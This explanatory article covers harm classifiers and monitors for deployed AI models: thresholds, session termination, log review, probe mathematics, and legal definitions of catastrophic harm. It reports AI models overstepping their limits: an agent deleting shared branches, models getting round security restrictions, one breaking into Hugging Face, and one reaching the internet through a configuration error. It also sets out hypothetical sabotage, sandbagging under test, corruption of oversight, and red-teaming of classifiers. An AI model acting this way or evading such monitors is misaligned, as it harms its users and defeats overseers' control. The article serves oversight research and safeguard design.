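# Monitoring Deployed AI Models with Harm Classifiers: Thresholds, Session Termination and Log Review under Privacy Limits

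## The proposal: score the model, stop the session, read the log

A harm classifier is an automated system that reads an AI model's inputs and outputs and scores how likely they are to involve a defined kind of harm. The provider, the company that runs the model and its monitoring, chooses a score above which it will act. It may withhold a single answer or end the conversation, and sometimes an employee reads the log afterwards to find out what happened.

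The more familiar method, training a model to refuse, changes the model itself. A classifier is a separate check that is supposed to work when that training fails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists classifiers, session termination and human review among the safeguards its members use or are researching.

### One session from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, describes a small accident that shows how the parts fit together. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for letting one of its Claude models write and run code on a user's machine. The model works as an agent, which means it takes a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a piece of software, and they can sit on the user's own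 machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

A monitor scoring that agent's session might give the request 0.03, the listing of branches 0.05 and the delete command 0.91 (these numbers are invented). The provider has set its threshold, the score above which it acts, at 0.8. The delete command's score passes the threshold, an event called a flag, and the provider's system stops the whole session before the command runs. A session is a connected series of exchanges or agent actions, and its stored text and actions are the log. An employee with permission to read the log sees a vague request followed by an irreversible command, and concludes that the flag was right.

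If the user had plainly asked to delete every old branch on the server, the same command would have been harmless and the flag would have been a false positive. An exchange is a user's input together with the model's response. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags, and recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so at 0.5 the provider would catch more harmful commands but also interrupt more harmless ones. Anthropic built a classifier for Claude Code that judges single actions rather than whole exchanges. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. In a set of 52 dangerous actions from real cases of overreach, it let through 17%, a recall of 83%. The recall figure is rough because the set is so small.

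Nobody would call a few lost branches a catastrophe. The people who first proposed this kind of monitoring had much worse in mind.

### Grosse's sketch: watching the model's internals

In November 2024 Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on Anthropic's alignment research blog. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's scale for how dangerous a model's capabilities could be and how much protection they require. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, so Grosse was reasoning about models that did not exist. He imagined a developer who can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. That developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Grosse describes all of this as hypothetical, not as company policy or a prediction, and acknowledges that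 none of his three sketches fully addresses the risk.

The risk is sabotage by the model itself. Over many separate interactions, it might damage the organisation that uses it, for instance by adding subtle vulnerabilities to code. It might recognise that it is being tested and hide its abilities or motives until release. If the developer uses it to grade or monitor other models, it might corrupt that oversight. Running more tests is not enough, because the model could be gaming them.

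Grosse's first sketch tries to detect sabotage from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers a neural network produces at each layer as it processes text. Dictionary learning, often done with a network called a sparse autoencoder, breaks those numbers down into features, which are patterns that, with luck, correspond to ideas a person can name. The developer lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and looks for features that match. A weaker model, which the developer has less reason to distrust, labels the features automatically. Researchers also instruct the main model to misbehave, or push its activations in that direction, and note which features become active. People then review the candidates by hand and sort them into two groups, which the developer treats differently once the model is in use.

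| | Moderate concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Deception | Intent to carry out a harmful plan |
| In harmless use | Single activations are tolerable; frequent ones may point to a problem | Should activate very rarely |
| Immediate response | The system highlights the feature to the user | The system ends the session |
| Log | The developer collects a varied sample from users who have agreed | Researchers study the session if agreements permit; otherwise the developer contacts the user |
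| Consequence for the model | None specified | After more than a handful of activations, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one |

The shutdown is a failsafe in case alignment training fails, and the developer hopes it is never triggered. It is an independent check only if the developer keeps the features out of training, since a model trained against them might learn to suppress them. If researchers catch the model attempting an extremely harmful plan, the developer stops using that model and its close relatives and discloses the attempt publicly.

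Monitoring covers sabotage of the organisation and of oversight. For a model that hides its behaviour until release, Grosse adds an experiment. Researchers steer features related to truth so that the model acts as if convinced that it is being tested, or that nobody is watching, and compare its behaviour in the two cases. To show that the features can be trusted, Grosse relies on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and on contests in which a red team tries to build one that evades the monitoring.

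The sketch needs a set of features that reliably activate in harmful use but not in harmless use. Grosse points out that such a set may not exist, since a feature for harmful intent can be expected to activate when the model writes about Voldemort. An active feature is also seldom enough to establish what the model was doing, so somebody has to read the transcript, which a provider cannot do if it has guaranteed its customers privacy. Grosse leaves open whether any privacy-preserving analysis could replace reading the transcript. He is somewhat reassured that the two kinds of sabotage the monitoring covers arise mostly when a developer uses the model internally, and suggests that developers may have to accept unread logs when the model is used externally.

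### Kei's version: any classifier, any evidence

A user named Kei proposed a simpler version of this in a short comment on the forum LessWrong, probably in early 2025. Kei suggested replacing the features with a classifier that estimates the probability that the model is doing something catastrophically bad, and perhaps adding a second one for moderately bad behaviour. If the first classifier's probability exceeds some threshold, Kei's proposal is to stop the session and read the logs, "if allowed by privacy constraints". The classifier could use sparse-autoencoder features, other measurements of the model's internals, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or the sequence of its actions, though Kei thinks using all of them together would be best. Kei keeps Grosse's validation methods, which are to check that the score is high when a model organism is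 trying to do something bad and low when it is not, and to have a red team attack the whole system.

Grosse's sketch depends on one branch of research, dictionary learning, though he allows that supervised probes (small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations) could fill the same role. Kei's version avoids this dependence because it would work with a text classifier that a provider can build today. It also replaces the sketch's hand-picked list of features with a single adjustable number.

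With a classifier that reads only text, researchers lose a test available in Grosse's sketch, where they can switch off a suspicious feature and see whether the harmful behaviour stops. If it does, that is evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Kei grants that such experiments depend on what information goes into the classifier. A trained classifier also needs examples of what it is meant to detect, and real examples of a model attempting a catastrophe are scarce.

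The preference for giving the classifier everything is also open to doubt. When Anthropic built its classifier for Claude Code, it removed the agent's own messages from the input so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. Including those messages and the agent's tool results made the classifier perform worse on a test set of real cases of overreach. This result comes from one product and a small test set, but it counts against assuming that more evidence always improves the score.

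### Misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model

Grosse and Kei are both concerned with what the model itself does, whereas most deployed harm classifiers monitor for people using the model to do harm.

Grosse proposes separate monitors for user misuse, where someone asks the model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and model misbehaviour, where the model acts against the user or the provider, even if the request was innocent. All his sketches also include an ordinary trust-and-safety filter that checks every output for anything overtly bad, such as instructions for making a weapon. If it finds something, it cuts off the response and flags it for analysis. The feature monitoring is in addition to this filter.

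Misuse flags and misbehaviour flags call for different reactions. A provider with millions of users should expect misuse flags every day, and each is evidence about one account. A misbehaviour flag is evidence about the model, and so about every other session running it, which is why a handful are enough to make Grosse's developer withdraw the model. Showing the user a warning also makes more sense when the user is the likely victim than when the user is the suspect.

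Published safety policies focus mainly on misuse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report defines deployment safeguards as measures against the unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities. All twelve policies cover weapons, cyberattacks or some other malicious use. Three, from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, name misalignment or loss of control as a threat, and a few others list related capabilities, such as autonomous replication.

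Deployed classifiers follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers for the newer models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover more. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page current in October 2026, they check every request for offensive hacking techniques, much of dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its output, and some work on building frontier models. All these categories concern what a user might be trying to obtain. By default, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, and Anthropic admits that the checks also flag legitimate work.

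Classifiers for model misbehaviour have reached ordinary customers. The one in Claude Code checks the agent's actions before they run. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that this classifier would be on by default for most subscription plans. It first blocks only the individual action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over approvals.

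The classifier is meant to catch milder behavior than that of Grosse's saboteur. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager to help, it makes an honest mistake, it reads hostile instructions that somebody planted in a file or web page, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The company tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, and said in March 2026 that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. It argues that blocking a dangerous action works whatever the cause. That seems right for a crude deletion, but is less convincing for damage that a model spreads over many steps, each of which looks acceptable.

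OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a version of this problem in a model that works by itself for long periods. During internal use, the model got round security restrictions to complete its tasks, sometimes through steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Of the systems described here, this monitor is closest to what Grosse and Kei proposed, though OpenAI reported it for internal use only.

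### The decisions a provider has to take

Whatever danger it is concerned about, a provider that wants such a monitor must answer six questions, roughly in this order, because each answer limits the later ones.

1. Define the harm. Somebody has to write down which acts count, and which of them are grave enough to justify ending a session.
2. Score. The provider decides what the classifier reads (text, actions, written reasoning, internal activations) and how that becomes a number.
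3. Set the threshold. This fixes how many harmless sessions the provider will interrupt for the sake of each harmful one it catches.
4. Respond. Blocking one action, switching to a weaker model, pausing for the user and ending the session carry different costs when the flag is wrong.
5. Test. The provider needs cases where it already knows the right answer, including some that a capable opponent has built to escape detection.
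6. Review. People read the logs of flagged sessions where law and contract permit. Some customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing them, and then there may be no log to open.

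## What counts as catastrophic and as moderate harm

Grosse and Kei both want two grades of harm, but neither specifies how large a harm must be to belong in the upper one. A provider has to settle this in writing, because the people who label examples for the classifier will otherwise draw the line in different places. One workable pair of definitions is:

- Catastrophic: the model gives help or takes an action that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An attempt by the model to escape its provider's control or disable monitoring also belongs here, even if no damage follows.
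- Moderate: the model gives help or takes an action that breaks the provider's rules and could hurt people or property, but only on a smaller scale.

Anything that fits neither definition counts as harmless. The figures in the definition of catastrophic harm come from state law. Moderate harm has no comparable source, so a provider has to define it using its own rules on fraud, harassment, ordinary hacking and so on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, mentions in a footnote that the company's safeguards address many harms below the framework's top grade, but does not define a lower grade.

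### The numbers in law and company policy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, and ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contains its definitions. The table compares both laws with OpenAI's Framework.

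| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm |
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Thousands dead or gravely injured |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
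| Scope | A single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control | The same | Mainly biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities |

Older descriptions of the New York law give a different figure. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier bill aimed at "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it aligned key definitions with California's. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

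OpenAI has also changed its definition. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals", while the 2025 version refers to thousands. The definition may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considers the Framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model called Astra at the Framework's highest level for cyber capability.

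OpenAI uses a second definition for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's act and the EU's code of practice, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. California also counts serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would exceed the state's threshold but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI gives its figures as examples of severe harm, not as a complete definition.

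A chemical attack that killed 200 people would therefore be a catastrophe in both states but fall short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. A death threshold helps a provider decide which subjects are dangerous enough for the upper grade, but it can't be used to sort individual exchanges within a subject, because the text that helps someone make a nerve agent is the same whether the release later kills 60 people or 6,000. The lower threshold is the safer choice, because a provider that adopts the higher one might leave out a subject that the law already treats as catastrophic.

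### From consequences to content

All these definitions describe events in the world, but a classifier receives a question about a laboratory procedure, or a list of commands, before any such event has happened, and probably none will. The state laws also tie the risk to a developer's activity as a whole, from training to deployment, rather than to any one exchange.

Company policies come closer, but they mostly describe what a model can do. OpenAI calls its levels of capability "capability thresholds", which are separate from a classifier's threshold. Its "High" level for biology and chemistry, for example, covers a model that can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. Astra's level for cyber means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A provider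 can use a capability level to decide which models to monitor, but not which exchanges to flag, because a model has the same capability in every session, including harmless ones.

Copying the legal wording into a labelling guide would not work either. Read literally, the cyberattack clause covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover a criminal who directs the model step by step into a hospital's network. The weapons clause does cover someone who gets expert help with a weapon one question at a time.

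So somebody has to write a rule that connects the harm to things a classifier can read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, does this with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the content a model may and may not provide. In Anthropic's example, a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not. Anthropic also calls the principles that guide its models' own behaviour a constitution, but that is a different document, described in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

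A very short constitution for the four kinds of weapon might look like this (the entries are illustrative).

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | How nerve agents affect the body and how hospitals treat exposure | A method for making one, or for getting round controls on its ingredients |
| Biological | How viruses copy themselves, how vaccines work, standard laboratory technique | How to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or escape a vaccine |
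| Radiological | How hospitals shield radiation sources, what to do after exposure | How to obtain such a source and disperse it |
| Nuclear | How reactors work, the history of arms treaties | How to design a working weapon or produce the material for one |

The allowed column lists the harmless content most similar to what is forbidden. It is as important as the forbidden column because without it a classifier could learn that any mention of a virus is dangerous. The people who check flags can use the same document, so that they and the classifier apply one standard. When the provider finds a gap, it can add an entry and produce new training examples from it.

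The people who write a constitution's forbidden column start from the harm and ask where an attacker would get stuck. The capability tiers in OpenAI's governance document give some guidance. The lowest tier covers finding scientific literature, collecting public information and even step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A model reaches the next tier when it gives a novice accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to find in open sources, and that lets the novice solve problems when the work goes wrong. A constitution that forbids every set of instructions on a weapons topic is therefore stricter than OpenAI's measure of a dangerous capability.

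Public availability is especially hard to turn into a labelling rule. New York's definition leaves out risks from information that anyone can get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). OpenAI's comparison with 2021 has a similar effect, and neither rule exempts an answer just because another chatbot would have given it. But a classifier usually has no way to check whether information is available elsewhere. The constitution replaces that question with simpler ones about the topic and the level of detail, so the classifier will flag some answers that the law would not count. For weapons this seems acceptable, because a model that assembles scattered public facts into a working plan has saved an attacker much of the labour.

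OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Whoever writes a constitution may therefore not know everything it should forbid, and could not publish the full list if they did.

For an agent, the entries have to describe conduct instead of content. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* covers models that its staff use with access to the company's code and internal systems. A Chinese report on the post, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, lists the main conduct OpenAI guards against in this setting: getting round security restrictions, leaking data, and sending sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. A monitor can check for each of these without estimating the damage that might follow.

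### One score with two thresholds, or two classifiers

Once a provider has defined both grades of harm, it can train one classifier to score severity and set two thresholds on the score, a lower one for moderate harm and a higher one for catastrophic harm. Or it can train two classifiers, one for each definition. The first design costs less, but its score mixes how severe the harm is with how confident the classifier is.

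Suppose the labellers give harmless exchanges a 0, moderate ones 0.5 and catastrophic ones 1. A classifier that has learned these labels well will return roughly the average label for exchanges like the one it is reading:

score = 0.5 × P(moderate) + 1 × P(catastrophic)

Here P stands for the probability that the exchange belongs to that grade. Take three invented cases, with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.8.

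| | P(moderate) | P(catastrophic) | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty fraud, almost certain | 0.96 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Possible weapons work | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fainter signs of weapons work | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first two get the same score and the same response, although one is a small fraud and the other is close to an even chance of a weapons project. The third passes neither threshold, so the provider ignores a one-in-five chance of weapons work. A moderate score can therefore mean either a clear case of minor harm or a suspected case of grave harm. The fraud needs a proportionate penalty, whereas the suspected weapons work needs a quick investigation.

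Changing the weights creates a different problem. If a catastrophic exchange counts a thousand times as much as a moderate one, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion of weapons work scores 1.0, slightly more than the near-certain fraud at 0.96. Innocent biology questions would then be in the same queue as fraud. That ranking may be right as a measure of expected harm, but the provider can't tell from it which response to choose.

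With separate classifiers for catastrophic and moderate harm, the provider can set a different threshold for each. It might act on a catastrophic score of 0.1 but require 0.9 for a moderate one. The provider then has to maintain two sets of rules and examples, and real examples of catastrophic harm are scarce. A very large fraud, on the border between the two, might also score too low on both classifiers to reach either threshold. To avoid this, the provider can train the moderate-harm classifier to flag catastrophic content as well, so that it can catch what the other misses.

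A single score suits a provider that is looking for one kind of harm and wants to respond according to its confidence. In Grosse's second sketch for Anthropic, a trusted, usually weaker model labels each response "Safe", "Unsure" or "Likely Malign". An "Unsure" label leads to a refusal but no alarm, because too many alarms would be false. A "Likely Malign" label brings in the safety team, and if the team confirms it, the developer halts the deployment and publishes a report. The middle label means weaker evidence of the same harm, whereas a feature of moderate concern in his first sketch, such as deception, is less harmful in itself. The two middle grades look alike on a diagram, and a provider that confuses them will respond to uncertain signs of catastrophic harm with measures designed for less serious harm.

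### Hard cases

Grosse warns that a model writing about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, may be hard to distinguish by its features alone from one that is really considering a harmful plan. The content rule settles how to classify the novelist's text. A plot that depends on magic helps nobody cause harm, and a thriller can describe a poisoner's motives and the panic afterwards without giving usable instructions. A chapter that contains a working method is catastrophic content, even in fiction, because a reader can copy the method out. Detecting the model's own intentions remains difficult. The definition covers help the model gives and actions it takes, not motives it describes, but a monitor may be unable to tell from an activation whether a motive belongs to the model or to a character. It has a better chance if it also reads the surrounding text.

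A virologist who asks why her cell cultures keep dying is doing routine work, and her question is harmless under the constitution above. But help with failed experiments is part of what separates OpenAI's two lower tiers, because it is what novices lack most. The classifier cannot verify that she is a virologist, so a sensible rule depends on the organism and the step she asks about, and treats her stated profession as weak evidence at most. Ordinary cell culture stays allowed, while the same question about a dangerous pathogen may get an uncertain catastrophic score even when she is honest. Anthropic openly accepts that its checks on Claude Fable 5, which flag much of dual-use biology, will also flag honest questions.

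A security tester probing her own network may use the same commands as an attacker, and only the owner's permission makes them harmless. The exchange does not show whether she has that permission. Section 1420 is little help because it does not define "cyberattack". The provider's rule therefore has to mention permission and specify what counts as evidence of it, such as a verified account or a contract that names the systems under test. Without permission, the same probe is a moderate harm in most cases, but it is catastrophic when the target is something like a power grid, where success could injure many people.

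A user can ask ten separate questions, each of which is allowed, and end up with a plan that is not. If labellers judge single exchanges, they will correctly mark all ten as harmless, and the classifier will learn to let them through. The definition therefore has to specify the unit it applies to, and for this kind of harm the unit must be the session, or even an account's activity over several sessions. Adding up the scores of single exchanges would not work, because ten petty frauds could reach a high total without being as serious as a weapon, while ten harmless steps towards a weapon may each score close to zero.

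The last case is an agent that exceeds its authority for a harmless purpose. The agent in the earlier example made a moderate mistake when it deleted too many branches while tidying up. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. CNA cites the case as an example of models breaking rules while pursuing an assigned goal. Nobody died, so a definition based on consequences alone would class the break-in as moderate, like the deleted branches. A definition based on motive would also fail to separate them, because both agents were trying to finish a task.

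The upper grade includes escape from control because, as the Preparedness Framework warns, a model able to bypass monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to deal with every other risk. After a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September 2026 to get limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. New York's law will require developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deadline is 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that it happened, which presupposes that a monitor was running. None was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated what the model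 could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's account.

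## How a classifier turns an exchange into a score

A provider with written definitions of harm can label examples and train a classifier on them. It first has to decide how much of an interaction each score covers and what input the classifier receives.

### From a single token to a whole account

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A classifier can score anything from a single token to everything one account has done.

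| Unit | What its score can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The point at which a response turns harmful, early enough to cut it off | Anything that depends on the text still to come |
| Response | Usable instructions for a weapon, whatever the question was | A short answer whose meaning depends on the question |
| Exchange | What the response means as an answer to this request | A plan that the user spreads over several requests |
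| Session | A harmful series of steps, or an agent that drifts beyond its task | Work that continues in another session |
| Account | A project that lasts for weeks | A group that works through several accounts |

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the company assesses cyber risk over an entire operation or campaign because users can split a harmful plan into permitted steps. The report describes a similar difficulty in conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can.

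The larger units also have drawbacks. A session score may arrive after the harmful step, and an account score requires the provider to keep information from earlier sessions, which a contract may forbid. A provider can also combine units. For example, Anthropic's current system produces a score at every token, based on the whole exchange up to that token.

### What the classifier reads

The text of an exchange shows what a user could copy out and use, but not what an agent did with its tools. A record of the agent's actions shows this, but the same command can be a mistake, an instruction from the user or sabotage. The model's chain of thought sometimes includes the reason for a command, but that reason may be incomplete or false. Activations can carry information that never appears in the text, and collecting them takes little extra computation because the model already produces them. But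 they are only numbers and don't explain why a score was high.

Text is the easiest of these to work with. A text classifier is usually a language model trained to answer with a label, and some write out their reasons first. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on requests and responses from nine public test sets. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. GuardReasoner-8B, which writes out its reasons, took 792 milliseconds per input and had an average F1 of 84.0. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which labels directly, took 64 milliseconds and scored 84.5 with a lenient reading of its labels.

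The two classifiers also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing out reasons. It does show that a slower classifier that writes explanations is not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues built a classifier that reasons in its internal states and writes an explanation only when asked. On their own tests, it took 57 milliseconds and scored 84.9.

### Reading the answer together with the question

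*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete scoring system in unusual detail, along with the drawbacks and failures of earlier versions. Its authors all work at Anthropic. The classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that it generates from a constitution for that subject.

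In Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers, one read the user's prompt and another read the model's response by itself. Neither could judge a reply such as "Yes, but double the second quantity", which is harmless after a question about bread but may be catastrophic after one about a nerve agent. A vague request, in turn, may become clear only when the model starts to answer it.

The new design uses a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first and then, as the model writes, scores each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. The system stores the results of its earlier processing, so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new batch.

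To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Both systems had thresholds that made them refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

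The rate of discovery fell by more than half, but the counts were very small. If the two systems were equally easy to break and discoveries were independent, the new one would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The classifiers also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair.

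### A cheap check before the expensive one

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computing. Anthropic's next version was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and a second one, about three times its size, checks only those the first one flags.

If the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the provider runs an unnecessary second check, but the user notices nothing. The provider can therefore set the first threshold low. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, because the exchange never reaches the second classifier and the cascade cannot catch it, however good that classifier is. For this reason, Anthropic set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier red-teaming.

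About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If checking one exchange with the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes about 1/3 of a unit per exchange and the second adds an average of about 1/10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage uses less compute per check, but it accounts for about 77% of the total because it runs on every exchange. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the previous exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from moving the large classifier to a newer model, which had already cut its compute by a factor of three, rather than from the cascade.

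The first stage can check an exchange's topic rather than whether it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5 began with a classifier that checked only whether the content was about biology. This check is simple, but it sends every harmless biology question to the second stage.

The first stage used three-quarters of the compute, so any large further saving had to come from there. Anthropic replaced the small language model with a probe, which uses activations the guarded model has already computed.

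### Logits and the linear probe

A probe first produces a logit, a number that can be as low or as high as it likes. Zero means even odds that the content is harmful, a positive logit means that harm is more likely than not, and a negative one means the reverse. In mathematical terms a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The sigmoid function, written σ, turns a logit z into a score between 0 and 1:

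σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Logit | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The probe's formula is short:

score(t) = σ(W · a(t) + b)

a(t) is the list of the model's activations at token t, and W is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The number b shifts the total up or down. Training finds values of W and b that give harmful exchanges high scores and harmless ones low scores.

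Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with values 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and training had produced the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0 and a b of −1.0. The logit would be 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73.

Real models have many thousands of activations per token, but computing the sum still takes far less computation than running a second language model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

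The probe did surprisingly well for something so simple. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, which was better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as good as its large one. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers, which is a drawback for a provider with many biologist customers.

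These exchanges were a fixed set, so nobody was adapting the attacks to the probe. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the claim in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work for general readers, that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output.

### Averaging over sixteen tokens

The provider wants a score at every token so that it can cut off a response partway through. The exchange is flagged if the score passes the threshold at any point, so one mistakenly high score is enough to flag a harmless exchange. A long response contains thousands of tokens, and the probe could make this mistake at any of them.

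In training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits over the current token and the 15 before it:

z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

If 15 of the 16 tokens in a window have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25 and the score is 0.04. Without the averaging, that one token would have scored above 0.999 and stopped the response. Harmful text should keep the logits high over many tokens in a row, which makes the average high too. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

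Once the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces the fixed window of 16 logits with a running average. At each new token, the system moves the average slightly towards the latest logit, so it has to store only one number instead of 16. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the running average, because the fixed window already worked well and was easy to build.

### Training on a label for the whole exchange

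The labels create a second problem that averaging does not solve. Labellers mark the whole exchange, but the probe has to score it before it ends.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety. One continues with more safety advice and is labeled 0 (harmless), while the other continues with instructions for a weapon and is labeled 1 (harmful). Ordinary training gives every token the label of its exchange, so the shared paragraph is labeled harmless once and harmful once. The probe fits these labels best by scoring the paragraph 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

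Anthropic's solution is to give each token a weight in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The weight comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives by far the largest shares to the highest numbers:

weight(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄(s)/τ) over all tokens s)

loss = sum over all tokens of weight(t) × error(t)

The term error(t) is the usual binary cross-entropy penalty, which is near zero for a confident correct score and grows as the score becomes more confidently wrong. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest logits dominate, and Anthropic set it to 1.

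For example, suppose an exchange has just three scored tokens, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe detects no harm at the first two tokens but strongly signals it at the third.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done what the provider wants, but equal weights still penalize it heavily for the two low scores at the start. Softmax weights add almost no penalty for those scores. If the exchange is harmless, the probe has raised a false alarm that would have interrupted an innocent user, and softmax weights penalize this mistake about three times as heavily as equal weights do.

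The probe can't avoid the loss by giving low scores to everything. If all three logits of a harmful exchange were −4, their weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4, so training would still push the score up somewhere. Cunningham and colleagues don't weight confident low scores as heavily as confident high ones, because doing so would penalize the probe for correctly giving a confident low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

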